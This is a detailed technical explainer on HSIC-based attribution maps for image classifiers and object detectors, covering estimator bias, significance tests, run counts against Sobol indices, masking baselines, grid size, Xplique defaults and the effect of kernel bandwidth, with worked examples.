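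### Why an irrelevant patch scores above zero

With randomly drawn masks, the trace estimate is too high on average because its sums include n pairs in which a mask is compared with itself. In these pairs, both the bit and the output match exactly, which looks like dependence even if the network ignores the patch.

The size of the effect has a simple formula when the patch is irrelevant and both kernels give 1 for identical values, as the equality and Gaussian kernels do. The average score is then

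E[HSIC_n] = ((n − 1)/n²) · (1 − E[k(M, M')]) · (1 − E[l(Y, Y')])

where M is the patch's bit and (M', Y') comes from a second, independent mask. The exact HSIC is zero, so all of this is bias, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Suppose the example image has a third patch that the network ignores. Two independent fair bits agree half the time, so the first bracket is 1/2. The average of the sixteen entries of L is 0.684, so the last bracket is 0.316. The ignored patch therefore scores 0.158 · (n − 1)/n² on average. With 100 random masks, the average score is 0.0016, as much as the exact HSIC of patch 2, which does affect the output. With 1,536 masks, the average falls to 0.0001.

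Novello and colleagues estimated HSIC from 10,000 random points for a function of three inputs, two of which have an exact HSIC of zero with the output. The estimates for those two were small but nonzero, at 0.0000023 and 0.0000096, compared with 0.0179 for the third.

Dividing by (n − 1)² instead of n² slightly increases the bias, because it multiplies every score, including the average score of an irrelevant patch, by (n/(n − 1))². It therefore differs from the similar correction that makes a sample variance unbiased.

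An unbiased estimate has to leave out every product in which the same mask appears twice. Let K̃ and L̃ be K and L with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 be the vector of ones. Averaging each of the three terms over distinct masks only gives

HSIC_u = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 ] / (n(n − 3))

The unbiased estimator needs at least four masks and also takes about n² operations for n masks. For the four masks in the example, it gives 0.401 for patch 1 and −0.204 for patch 2. A negative value makes no sense as an amount of dependence, but the estimates for an irrelevant patch can average zero only if some of them are negative.

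To compare the two estimators, we can assign the bits to the four outputs in every possible order. This gives only three distinct cases, because there are three ways to split four masks into two pairs. The trace estimates for the three splits are 0.153, 0.0016 and 0.0034, which average to 0.053. The unbiased estimates are 0.401, −0.204 and −0.197, which average to zero.

If the distribution of the input is known, an unbiased estimate is simpler still. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Spatial Sets* (Chamanian, Piazzola and Ullmann, 2026) uses an input kernel whose centred version is known exactly, so the row means don't have to be estimated. It multiplies the centred input kernel by the output kernel and averages the product over all pairs of distinct runs. The same approach would work for mask bits, because the experimenter chooses their distribution. For fair bits, each pair of distinct runs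 would contribute +l/2 if the two masks agree about the patch and −l/2 if they disagree, and the score would be the average of these contributions.

Larsen and Alexanderian know of an unbiased estimator but keep the biased trace formula for its convenience. This is a reasonable choice for a heat map, because the bias raises the expected score of every ignored patch by the same amount if all patches are equally likely to be visible. The bias does more harm when someone reads a small positive score as evidence that a patch matters.

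### How fast the error falls

For a patch that affects the output's distribution, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many masks. The bias is of order 1/n, so in large samples the sampling error outweighs it. Larsen and Alexanderian give both rates.

The scores of irrelevant patches converge faster than those of relevant ones. Meynaoui and colleagues show that if the input and output are independent, the variance of the trace estimate is of order 1/n², so its standard deviation is of order 1/n. Doubling the number of masks halves both the average score of irrelevant patches and the spread of their scores.

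In general, no estimator of HSIC has an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). Consider a network that always outputs 0 when a patch is hidden, and outputs 1 with probability q when it is visible, depending on the other patches. With equality kernels and fair bits, the HSIC of the patch is q²/4, so the HSIC determines q. Only the masks that leave the patch visible, about n/2 of them, carry information about q. The standard error of a proportion estimated from n/2 independent draws is √(2q(1 − q)/n), and no unbiased estimate from the same draws has a smaller one.

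This argument assumes independent random masks and an estimator that uses one patch's bits and the outputs. Spreading the masks more evenly may reduce the error. Novello and colleagues draw theirs by Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the input space more uniformly than independent draws do.

In practice, HSIC needs a few hundred runs, according to Meynaoui and colleagues, who study simulations of nuclear reactor accidents. Larsen and Alexanderian's first-order index, which is a ratio of two HSIC estimates, settled after about 600 runs on the Ishigami function, a standard test model with three inputs.

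### Separating a score from noise

Because even an irrelevant patch has a positive score, we need to know how large a score chance alone can produce. We estimate this with a permutation test. We shuffle the patch's bits among the n runs while leaving the outputs in place, which breaks any dependence between them, then recompute the score. We repeat this B times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled scores that exceed the observed one. The test requires no new runs of the network, only more arithmetic on the matrices already in memory.

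In the four-mask example, a third of all shuffles reproduce patch 1's split or its mirror image, and so give the same score of 0.153. No other split scores higher, but counting these ties makes the p-value 1/3. Four masks are therefore too few to rule out chance, however strong the effect. With eight masks, half of them showing the patch, there are 35 splits if mirror images count as one, so the p-value can fall to 1/35, or about 0.03. Meynaoui and colleagues define the p-value with a strict inequality, which ignores ties. This hardly matters in a large sample, but here it would give patch 1 a p-value of zero.

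For large n, the test doesn't require shuffling. If the patch is irrelevant, n · HSIC_n approaches a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables, which are squares of standard normal variables. The weights depend on the kernels and the output's distribution. Meynaoui and colleagues approximate this sum by a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. Its shape is e²/v and its scale is nv/e, where e and v are the mean and variance of HSIC_n under independence. The p-value is the probability that a variable with this gamma distribution exceeds the observed n · HSIC_n, and they reject independence if the p-value is below 5 or 10 per cent.

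For the ignored third patch of the example, e is about 0.158/n. The variance v approaches 2 · HSIC(M, M) · HSIC(Y, Y)/n², which is 2 · 0.25 · 0.0948/n² = 0.047/n². The shape is then about 0.52 and the scale 0.30, and the estimate exceeds 0.6/n by chance one time in twenty. With 100 random masks, this threshold is 0.006. Patch 1 has an exact HSIC of 0.153, far above the threshold, but patch 2 has 0.0016, which is below it, so 100 masks would often fail to show that patch 2 matters. The threshold falls to 0.0016 at about 375 masks and to 0.0004 at 1,536.

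Testing each patch at the 5 per cent level will still produce false positives. If a network's output did not depend on any of the 49 patches in a 7 by 7 grid, between two and three would still pass on average. As the number of masks grows, the threshold falls, so even a patch with a tiny influence eventually passes, and its p-value is then a poor measure of its importance.

### Counting the runs

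Novello and colleagues base their case for HSIC largely on the number of network runs. They write that reducing the error to order N^(−1/2) takes N(d + 2) runs for the total Sobol indices and N runs for HSIC. The Sobol design has d + 2 tables of N masks, which are A, B and one C(i) for each patch. On a 7 by 7 grid, d is 49, so the Sobol indices take 51N runs. With 1,536 runs, HSIC has 1,536 masks to compare, but each total index has only 30 pairs of outputs.

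The two errors concern different quantities, though, and an equal rate does not guarantee equally reliable rankings. The comparison also sets HSIC against the more expensive of the two Sobol indices. A first-order index needs only the mean output for each value of an input, and a mask bit has only two values. One can therefore sort the outputs of the n masks by the patch's bit, take the mean of each group, and compute

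S_i = m̄(1 − m̄) · (mean output if visible − mean output if hidden)² / Var(Y)

The same n runs can be used for every patch, as with HSIC. In the four-mask example, the mean outputs are 0.85 and 0.15 for patch 1 and 0.55 and 0.45 for patch 2. The variance of Y is 0.125, so S_1 = 0.1225/0.125 = 0.98 and S_2 = 0.0025/0.125 = 0.02. This estimate is also biased upward, averaging about 1/n for an irrelevant patch.

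The saving in runs thus comes from scoring each patch separately, not from the kernel. The total index requires more runs because it needs pairs of masks that differ in a single patch. Such pairs almost never occur among random 49-bit masks, so the experimenter has to construct them and run the network on each.

The additional runs provide information about interactions. For example, if a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise, each patch's bit is independent of the output, so each patch has an HSIC and a first-order Sobol index of zero, but a total index of 1. HSIC still detects an interaction from the n masks if the interaction makes the output's distribution depend on a single patch. For the earlier network whose output changes from 0 to ±1 when patch 1 appears, the first-order index of patch 1 is zero, but its HSIC with equality kernels is 3/16.

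With continuous inputs the first-order index is more expensive, because no two runs share exactly the same value of an input and sorting into two groups is impossible. A common solution is the pick-freeze scheme, which runs the model in pairs that share the value of one input and differ in all the others. The covariance between the paired outputs estimates the variance of the conditional mean. Chamanian and colleagues use two sets of n runs for each input and one further set for the total variance, so they need n(2d + 1) runs for all first-order indices. The counts for 49 inputs and n = N = 1,000 are:

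| Score | Runs | With 49 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC | n | 1,000 |
| First-order Sobol, binary masks sorted by bit | n | 1,000 |
| First-order Sobol, pick-freeze scheme of Chamanian and colleagues | n(2d + 1) | 99,000 |
| Total Sobol, standard design | N(d + 2) | 51,000 |

The pick-freeze scheme in the table uses more model evaluations than necessary. Tables A, B and C(i) also yield the first-order indices, because row j of B and row j of C(i) share only the value of input i.

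Chamanian and colleagues applied HSIC and Sobol indices to a simulated hydrogen flame with five uncertain inputs, among them the ratio of fuel to oxidiser and two boundary temperatures. The output was the region where the temperature stayed at or below 700 kelvin. Each run solves a system of differential equations over 500 time steps, which seriously limits how many runs are practical. At n = 1,000, one set of HSIC scores takes 1,000 runs, while first-order Sobol indices take 11,000.

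They repeated each estimate ten times at this sample size. Both methods ranked the inputs similarly and put the fuel ratio first, but for some parts of the flame the estimates varied too much to order the remaining inputs. They then repeated the HSIC estimates with 10,000 runs each. The scatter shrank, the order stayed the same, and differences between the weaker inputs became clearer. They did not do this for the Sobol indices, which would have taken 110,000 runs per estimate. The study confirms that HSIC needs fewer runs than Sobol indices for continuous inputs, but also shows that even a thousand runs may be too few to rank inputs of similar importance.

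### The convergence experiment

Novello and colleagues measured how quickly the heat maps stabilise as the number of forward passes grows. They took 100 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and explained the predictions of the classifier EfficientNet on a 7 by 7 grid. For each of HSIC, RISE and the total Sobol index, they computed a reference map from 13,000 forward passes and compared it with maps made from fewer passes. They used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the patches in the same order. HSIC approached its reference with far fewer passes than the other two methods.

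The design used for the Sobol index explains much of the gap. Even the reference's 13,000 passes give only about 255 pairs of outputs per patch, so the Sobol reference map is noisier than the HSIC one. This noise lowers the correlation that any smaller sample can reach.

RISE uses every mask for every patch, as HSIC does, so its slower convergence must have another cause. The lack of centring may be part of the cause. RISE divides its sum of outputs by the expected number of masks that show the patch, not the actual number. If an irrelevant patch is visible by chance in 55 of 100 masks instead of 50, its score is about 10 per cent too high. HSIC avoids this noise by subtracting the mean of the bits.

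Rank correlation also gives equal weight to all 49 patches, including those the network ignores. The ignored patches are in random order in every map, so the correlation can be well below 1 even when the order of the patches that matter is stable. Agreement with a method's own reference measures only how repeatable the map is, so a score that converged quickly to the wrong ranking would do just as well.

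The comparison doesn't include a first-order Sobol index computed from the same masks as HSIC. Since the two would use identical runs, any difference in convergence would come from the kernel. Without that index, the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing whole distributions from the benefit of using every mask for every patch.

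## Scoring image regions with HSIC, step by step

The method of Novello and colleagues explains one output of a network for one photograph at a time. Their main tests use a 7 by 7 grid, so d = 49, and either 764 or 1,536 masks. The steps are:

1. Draw n masks of d bits each, where every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
2. Enlarge each mask to the size of the image, so that each bit fills one square block.
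3. Blend the image with a black baseline, which leaves the pixels of visible patches unchanged and sets all others to zero.
4. Run the network on the n masked images and record the outputs y_1, ..., y_n.
5. Build the matrix L from the outputs with a Gaussian kernel, and a matrix K for each patch from its bits.
6. Give each patch the score tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².
7. Enlarge the grid of d scores to the size of the image and lay it over the photograph as a heat map.

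In step 1, Novello and colleagues use Latin hypercube sampling. For each patch, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces, pick one number from each piece, shuffle the n numbers and round them to get the bits. If n is even, every patch is visible in exactly half of the masks, or 768 out of 1,536. With independent coin flips, the count would typically differ from 768 by about 20.

The masks are then no longer independent of one another, although the significance tests for HSIC assume that they are. A reply in *I am trying to perform screening with HSIC coeff*, a forum thread for the statistics library OpenTURNS, warns that an optimised Latin hypercube, which arranges the values of all inputs jointly to spread the points out, breaks this assumption and biases the results in ways that are hard to assess. A plain Latin hypercube shuffles each patch's bits separately. If the network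 ignores a patch, another shuffle of that patch's bits is just as likely and leaves the outputs unchanged, so the permutation test remains valid for that patch.

Step 2 enlarges the mask by giving each pixel the value of the nearest bit, without smoothing, so every patch is either fully visible or fully hidden, unlike in RISE. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, each patch is a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Step 7 does smooth the scores, using bilinear interpolation to blend neighbouring ones. This blending produces the gradual colour changes in the finished heat map, but the method measures nothing finer than a patch.

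### Which output to score

For a classifier, Y is the logit of the class under study, which is its raw score before the softmax. Using the logit rather than the probability affects the map because the Gaussian kernel compares outputs by their distance. If only this class's logit changes, a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 is a difference of just 0.009, but the logit rises by 2.3. However, the logit leaves out the competing classes, so hiding a patch that supports a rival class can raise the probability of the class under study without changing its logit.

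Xplique, an open-source library that includes the method, leaves this choice to the user. By default, it scores the number the model returns for the chosen class, according to DEEL's documentation page, *Hsic Attribution Method*. This number is a logit if the model ends before the softmax and a probability otherwise.

The output kernel also needs a bandwidth, for which Novello and colleagues give "the median of the output". The four-mask example uses this median, 0.5, as its bandwidth. A more common rule takes the median distance between pairs of outputs, which would be 0.65 in the example. The difference between the two rules matters more for logits. Adding a constant to every output moves the median but leaves the distances unchanged. Logits can also be negative, so their median may lie close to zero. The first rule would then give a tiny bandwidth, and the kernel would treat all outputs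 as different from one another. In that limit, every patch visible in half of the masks gets the same score, 1/(2n) with the n² version of the estimate, and the heat map is blank.

### A single output for an object detector

An object detector returns many proposals for each image rather than a single number to score. Each proposal has the corners of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each class. The list changes when part of the image is hidden, so the third proposal for one masked image may not correspond to the third for another.

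Novello and colleagues adopt the solution of D-RISE, an extension of RISE that Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, developed for detectors. The user fixes a target detection t, with a box and a class. For each masked image, the output is the similarity of the target to the proposal that matches it best:

Y = max_j [ IoU(box_t, box_j) · cos(P_t, P_j) · O_j ]

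IoU, or intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. P_t and P_j are the lists of class probabilities, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and O_j is the objectness of proposal j. The last factor is left out for detectors that don't report objectness. Because the factors multiply, a proposal gets a high value only if every factor is high.

Suppose the target is a dog in a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector detects only dogs and cats. For one masked image, it proposes a box of the same size, shifted 20 pixels to the right, with class probabilities of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat and an objectness of 0.9. The IoU is 8,000/12,000 = 0.67 and the cosine is 0.97, so the similarity is 0.58. A second proposal matches the target box exactly and has the same objectness, but a dog probability of only 0.1. Its cosine is 0.11 and its similarity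 is 0.10. The output for this mask is the larger similarity, 0.58.

Once each masked image has such a number, HSIC works as it does for a classifier. The same detector runs can be reused for every object in the picture, because only the comparison with the target changes. A user can also draw a box around an object the detector missed and score the patches with that box as the target.

The combined number mixes location and class, so a patch may score highly because hiding it moves the box, even if the detector still assigns a high probability to "dog". Xplique uses the same product by default but, according to DEEL's *object detection*, also lets the user explain position, objectness and class separately. Taking the maximum can also mislead in a crowded scene, where the best match for one masked image may be a neighbouring object's box.

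### The score as a distance between two output distributions

With a fair mask bit and the equality kernel, the exact HSIC has a simple form. The centred kernel is +1/2 if two masks agree about the patch and −1/2 if they disagree. Centring one of the two kernels is enough, so

HSIC(M_i, Y) = E[k_c(M_i, M_i') l(Y, Y')]

Let Z and Z' be independent outputs with patch i visible, and W and W' independent outputs with it hidden. Two random masks both show the patch with probability 1/4, both hide it with probability 1/4, and disagree with probability 1/2. Splitting the expectation into these cases gives

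HSIC(M_i, Y) = (1/4)(1/2) E[l(Z, Z')] + (1/4)(1/2) E[l(W, W')] − (1/2)(1/2) E[l(Z, W)]

= (1/8) { E[l(Z, Z')] + E[l(W, W')] − 2 E[l(Z, W)] }

The expression in braces is the squared MMD between the two output distributions, so

HSIC(M_i, Y) = (1/8) MMD²(Y with patch i visible, Y with patch i hidden)

One can thus score a patch by sorting the outputs into two groups by the patch's bit and measuring how far apart the groups are. In the four-mask example, the outputs are 0.8 and 0.9 with patch 1 visible, and 0.1 and 0.2 with it hidden. The average similarity is 0.990 within each group and 0.379 between them. The squared MMD is 0.990 + 0.990 − 2 · 0.379 = 1.222, and the score is an eighth of that, 0.153, as before. For patch 2, one group is 0.2 and 0.9, and the other is 0.1 and 0.8. The average similarity is 0.688 within each group and 0.681 between them, which gives a squared MMD of 0.0127 and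 a score of 0.0016.

If a patch is visible with probability p instead of 1/2, the factor 1/8 becomes 2p²(1 − p)². The trace estimate that divides by n² follows the same formula, with p replaced by the fraction of masks that show the patch. When n is even, Latin hypercube sampling makes this fraction exactly 1/2 for every patch, which keeps unequal visibility from affecting the scores.

The input kernel has hardly any influence on the result. For any kernel k on a fair bit, the same calculation gives

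HSIC(M_i, Y) = (1/16) [ k(0, 0) + k(1, 1) − 2k(0, 1) ] · MMD²

The bracket is 2 for the equality kernel and 1 for the linear kernel. With either kernel it is the same for every patch, so changing the input kernel rescales the heat map without changing the ranking of the patches. Novello and colleagues add 1/2 to the equality kernel, which they need for scoring pairs of patches, but the constant cancels for a single patch.

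Anything HSIC detects beyond a difference in means must therefore come from the output kernel. With the linear kernel l(y, y') = yy', the squared MMD is the squared difference between the two mean outputs, and HSIC equals S_i · Var(Y)/2, where S_i is the first-order Sobol index. All patches share the same Var(Y), so HSIC would rank them as the first-order index does. With the Gaussian kernel, HSIC also detects differences in the spread or shape of the output distributions.

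A richer input kernel could help only if the masks had more than two levels, as in the Sobol method of Fel and colleagues, where patches can be partly faded. Binary masks provide no data on how the output responds to such patches.

### The missing sign

The score compares outputs by the distance between them, regardless of which is larger, so it doesn't show whether a patch supports the class or counts against it. If we replace each output Y in the four-mask example with 1 − Y, showing patch 1 lowers the output by 0.7 instead of raising it. The similarities stay the same, so the patch still scores 0.153. In a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the dog's patches may be among the highest-scoring for "cat" because showing them lowers the model's output for that class.

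Some other maps carry a sign. The *Tutorial* for XAITK, a toolkit for explaining models, describes a D-RISE implementation with values from −1 to 1, where negative values mean a decrease in class confidence. For HSIC, the user can get a sign by subtracting the mean output with the patch hidden from the mean output with it visible. This requires no further runs, but it fails for patches that change the distribution of the output without changing its mean, which is where HSIC adds most.

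Novello and colleagues show a photograph in which the detector YOLOv4 labelled a zebra as a cat. The HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the bottom right corner, and they think this cat explains the error. This is plausible, but the map alone shows only that the detection depended on that corner. To support the claim that the cat caused the wrong label, one would also need to check that the similarity score was higher on average when the corner was visible.

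### Images the network never saw in training

The scores measure how the network responds to images that are about half black. On a 7 by 7 grid, a random mask leaves 24.5 of the 49 patches visible on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so nearly all masks leave between 14 and 35 visible. The classifier was probably not trained on such images, and a patch that matters in them may not matter in the intact photograph.

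Patches that matter can also score zero. Suppose a network recognises an object only when at least 40 of the 49 patches are visible. A random mask shows that many about once in 216,000 draws. A sample of 1,536 masks would almost certainly contain none, so the output would be constant and every patch would score zero.

Showing each patch with a higher probability brings the masked images closer to the original but makes the estimates less precise. The factor 2p²(1 − p)² falls from 0.125 at p = 0.5 to 0.016 at p = 0.9, where only a tenth of the masks hide a given patch. RISE and the Sobol method also produce images far from the original, since they hide large parts of it at once. Occlusion changes the image less because it hides only one patch at a time.

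Novello and colleagues raise a similar concern about a test of heat maps that starts from a black image and adds patches back in order of importance. They trust it less than the opposite test, which removes patches from the photograph, because a black image is far from the original and the choice of baseline probably distorts the result. The same argument applies to the half-black images they use to compute the scores.

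### The choice of baseline

If all pixels in a patch are already zero, masking it with a black baseline changes nothing. The masked image is the same whether the patch's bit is 0 or 1, so the output is independent of the bit and HSIC is exactly zero. This holds even if the network relies on the patch, for example on the dark back of a penguin. With a white baseline, the same patch could score highly.

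Zero doesn't always mean black, either. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour of the training images from each input picture. If the masking comes after that step, zero stands for the average colour.

All masking methods share this dependence on the baseline. Slides on Xplique by ANITI (2022), an AI research institute in Toulouse, list it among the drawbacks of RISE. Xplique users can blur the hidden patches instead of blacking them out, and can compare the maps from several baselines. If a patch scores highly with all of them, its score is less likely to be caused by the choice of baseline.

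### The size of the grid

On a coarse grid, one patch may contain both a small object and part of its background, and the patch's single score cannot separate their effects. A finer grid locates the object better but divides its effect among more patches. Suppose the output is the fraction of an object's patches that are visible. If the object covers 4 patches, each accounts for 1/4 of the output's variance. Halving the side of each patch gives 16 patches that account for 1/16 each. These weaker effects are harder to tell from chance, so a finer grid needs more masks.

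D-RISE has the same trade-off. Petsiuk, Jain and their co-authors used 5,000 masks for most of their images and found that 30 by 30 masks produced maps with more speckles than 16 by 16 masks did. They attribute the speckles to fine masks needing more samples.

Tests of heat maps don't settle which grid is best. Novello and colleagues tried grids from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10 with the classifier MobileNetV2 on 1,000 images. Finer grids did better on the test that removes patches from the photograph, and coarser grids did better on the test that adds them to a black image. They attribute this to the first test favoring sharp maps and the second favoring spread-out ones.

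### Evidence that appears in several patches

In the earlier example of the two eyes, where either one is enough, HSIC with equality kernels gives each eye a score of 1/16. The score falls quickly as the number of interchangeable patches grows. Let Y = 1 if at least one of r patches is visible, and Y = 0 otherwise. A given patch makes a difference only when all the others are hidden, which has probability 2^−(r−1), and its HSIC is

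HSIC = (1/4) · 4^−(r−1)

Each additional copy divides the score by four. With five copies, the score is about 0.001. With ten, only one or two masks out of 1,536 hide all the copies, so the sample contains almost no evidence that any of them matters.

A heat map shows only relative importance, so low scores are a problem only when they affect some patches more than others. This happens when an image contains both repeated and unique evidence. Suppose the logit rises by 1 if at least one of five striped patches of a tiger is visible, and by 0.2 if a patch of grass is visible. Showing one striped patch raises the mean output by 1/16, or about 0.06, whereas showing the grass raises it by 0.2. With a linear output kernel, the grass scores about ten times as high as any one striped patch, although the stripes together have five times its effect.

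RISE would also rank the grass first, since it compares mean outputs. The exact total Sobol index is more robust to repetition. When the output depends only on r interchangeable patches, each patch's index stays above 1/2, because the variance in the denominator shrinks along with the patch's effect. But estimating the index still requires masks that hide all the other copies, and these are just as rare.

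### Software and default settings

Novello and colleagues published their own code, and Xplique provides the method as a ready-made function. In September 2025, when version 1.4.0 was the newest release, Xplique's documentation listed defaults that differed from the settings in the paper:

| Setting | Xplique default, September 2025 | Novello and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8 by 8 | 7 by 7 |
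| Masks | 500 | 764 or 1,536 |
| Sampling | Sobol sequence | Latin hypercube |
| Hidden patches | replaced by a baseline | replaced by black |

The default therefore uses a finer grid with fewer masks. Since the bias of the trace estimate is proportional to 1/n, a patch the model ignores scores about three times as high by chance with 500 masks as with 1,536. The library uses a Sobol sequence because its Latin hypercube sampler requires a newer version of another package. A Sobol sequence is a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, and using one here doesn't involve computing Sobol indices.

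DEEL, the research project behind Xplique, recommends a 7 by 7 grid, 750 or 1,500 masks and Latin hypercube sampling. For small objects it advises a finer grid with more masks, but warns that the computer can then run out of memory. By default, the software builds an array with one entry for each combination of patch and pair of masks, which is 110 million entries for 49 patches and 1,500 masks. Users can choose to split the calculation into smaller batches instead.

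Xplique has changed since then. pepy.tech's *xplique*, a page of download statistics, lists 2.0.2 as the latest version, released on 25 September 2026, but version 1.3.1, from November 2023, still accounted for 78 per cent of downloads over the last quarter. Setting the grid, the number of masks and the sampler explicitly avoids relying on any one version's defaults. The September 2025 documentation misleadingly describes the output of the HSIC function as total Sobol indices, but the function returns HSIC scores.

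## What HSIC detects compared with gradient, perturbation and variance scores

With binary masks, HSIC and the first-order Sobol index can use the same network runs. They also rank the patches in the same order when HSIC uses a linear output kernel, so any difference in ranking comes from using a Gaussian output kernel instead.

### From the Sobol index to HSIC

With the linear output kernel, the HSIC of a fair mask bit is half the numerator of the first-order Sobol index:

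HSIC(M_i, Y) = ½ Var(E[Y | M_i]) = (ȳ_1 − ȳ_0)² / 8

Here ȳ_1 is the mean output over the random masks that show patch i, and ȳ_0 is the mean output over those that hide it. The second equality holds because the conditional mean takes each of these two values with probability 1/2. For patch 1 in the four-mask example, this gives an HSIC of 0.061.

Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, extends the link to other kernels. Mercer's theorem splits a continuous kernel on a closed, bounded range of outputs into a sum of products, l(y, y') = Σ_r φ_r(y) φ_r(y'), where each φ_r is an ordinary function of the output. Da Veiga takes the squared MMD between the distribution of Y and its distribution given X_i, averages it over X_i, and shows that the result equals Σ_r Var(E[φ_r(Y) | X_i]). For a fair mask bit, this MMD index is exactly twice the HSIC, so

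HSIC(M_i, Y) = ½ Σ_r Var(E[φ_r(Y) | M_i])

HSIC thus adds up the numerators of many first-order Sobol indices, each for a different transformation of the output. The linear kernel has only the transformation φ(y) = y. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many, and one way to write them is

φ_r(y) = exp(−y²/2σ²) · (y/σ)^r / √(r!), for r = 0, 1, 2, ...

These are powers of y, damped so that they vanish for very large outputs. A patch can raise the score by changing the average of any of them. For instance, the r = 2 term changes with the spread of the outputs even if their mean stays the same.

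The additional terms do not help if the output has only two possible values, such as 1 for "cat" and 0 for "not cat". The probability of a 1 then determines the whole distribution, and this probability is also the mean. If p and q are the probabilities with the patch visible and hidden, and the kernel gives 1 for equal outputs and c for different ones, then

HSIC(M_i, Y) = (1 − c)(p − q)² / 4

Every such kernel with c below 1 gives the same patch ranking as the first-order Sobol index. A classifier whose softmax probability is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every mask comes close to this case. Logits usually vary more gradually, which gives the kernel more distinct output values to compare.

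### How the bandwidth changes the ranking

The Gaussian kernel's bandwidth σ determines how much weight HSIC gives to a shift in the mean compared with other changes. If σ is much larger than the differences between outputs, a series expansion of the kernel gives

HSIC(M_i, Y) ≈ (ȳ_1 − ȳ_0)² / (8σ²)

which again ranks patches by their first-order Sobol indices. If the two means are equal, this term vanishes and the next one takes over:

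HSIC(M_i, Y) ≈ (3/32) · (v_1 − v_0)² / σ⁴

where v_1 and v_0 are the variances of the output with the patch visible and hidden. In this range, doubling the bandwidth divides the score of a patch that shifts the mean by 4, but the score of a patch that changes only the spread by 16.

At the other extreme, a tiny bandwidth turns the Gaussian kernel into the equality kernel. A change of 0.01 in the logit then counts as much as a change of 5, which can produce the blank heat map described earlier.

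A model with three patches shows how much the order can change in between:

Y = 0.5 M_1 + (1 − M_1)(0.1 + 0.8 M_2) + 0.1 M_3

When patch 1 is visible, the first two terms add up to 0.5. When it is hidden, they give 0.9 or 0.1, depending on whether patch 2 is visible. Patch 3 always adds 0.1. With fair bits, the exact scores are:

| Score | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the mean output | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
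| First-order Sobol | 0 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Total Sobol | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| HSIC, σ = 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.035 | 0.081 |
| HSIC, σ = 0.4 | 0.042 | 0.053 | 0.0025 |
| HSIC, σ = 2 | 0.00014 | 0.0048 | 0.00029 |

All HSIC scores shrink as σ grows, so only the order within a row matters. With σ = 2, HSIC ranks the patches 2, 3, 1, like the first-order Sobol index. With σ = 0.4, the order is 2, 1, 3, like the total index. With σ = 0.05, patch 2 comes last, although it moves the mean the most. Patch 2 makes no difference when patch 1 is visible, which is half of the time, whereas patch 3 always moves the output by 0.1. A kernel this narrow treats outputs 0.1 apart as almost completely different.

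The more common of the two bandwidth rules mentioned earlier, the median heuristic, sets σ to the median distance between pairs of outputs. Larsen and Alexanderian also use it. Half of the pairs then have a similarity of at least exp(−1/2), or 0.61, and the rest have at most that. The kernel therefore distinguishes typical differences from small ones without treating all differing outputs as completely dissimilar. If the eight possible masks of the three-patch model appear once each, the median distance is 0.4, the bandwidth in the second HSIC row.

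The heuristic also makes the scores independent of the output's scale. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies σ by ten and leaves HSIC unchanged, so a photograph where masking moves the logit only between 5.00 and 5.01 can produce the same scores as one where it moves the logit between 0 and 10. Sobol indices are also independent of scale, because they divide by the output's variance, but multiplying by that variance recovers the size of the effect.

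The heuristic breaks down if most outputs are nearly equal. In the earlier two-eye example, where the output is 1 if at least one eye is visible, two random masks give the same output with probability 5/8. The median distance in a large sample is then zero, and the Gaussian formula divides by zero. A real network rarely returns identical outputs, but it may fail to recognise the object in most masked images. If it fails for 80 per cent of the masks, both masks fail in 64 per cent of the pairs, so σ reflects only the small differences among failed outputs. Changing σ requires no new network runs, so a user can compute the heat map for several bandwidths and check whether the order of the patches stays the same.

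Larsen and Alexanderian found in preliminary tests that the median heuristic loses its effectiveness for models with high-dimensional parameters. A single-patch score avoids high dimensions because it compares one bit with one number.

### Three models with two patches

Small models let us separate the effect of random masking from that of the kernel. The table below compares six scores for three such models, with each mask bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the output kernel exp(−(y − y')²/0.5), where σ = 0.5. For the gradient, M_1 and M_2 can take any value between 0 and 1, so that patches fade gradually. The gradient score is the absolute value of the slope when both patches are fully visible. The RISE contrast is the mean output with the patch visible minus the mean output with it hidden.

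| Output Y | Patch | Gradient | Occlusion | RISE contrast | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(M_1 + M_2, 1) | either | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 M_1 + (1 − M_1)(0.1 + 0.8 M_2) | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 M_1 + (1 − M_1)(0.1 + 0.8 M_2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.045 |
| M_1 + M_2 − 2 M_1 M_2 | either | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

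Most of the columns follow from one quantity. Let D be the change in the output when a patch goes from hidden to visible while the rest of the mask stays fixed. D can depend on the rest of the mask. Occlusion reports D for a single case, in which all other patches are visible. The RISE contrast is the average E[D] over random masks. For fair, independent bits, the Sobol indices are

S_i = E[D]² / (4 Var(Y)) and S_Ti = E[D²] / (4 Var(Y))

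Positive and negative values of D can cancel in the first-order index but not in the total index, which squares D before averaging.

HSIC compares two pools of outputs: all those with the patch visible and all those with it hidden. It is not a function of D, and it does not depend on which visible and hidden outputs come from the same setting of the other patches.

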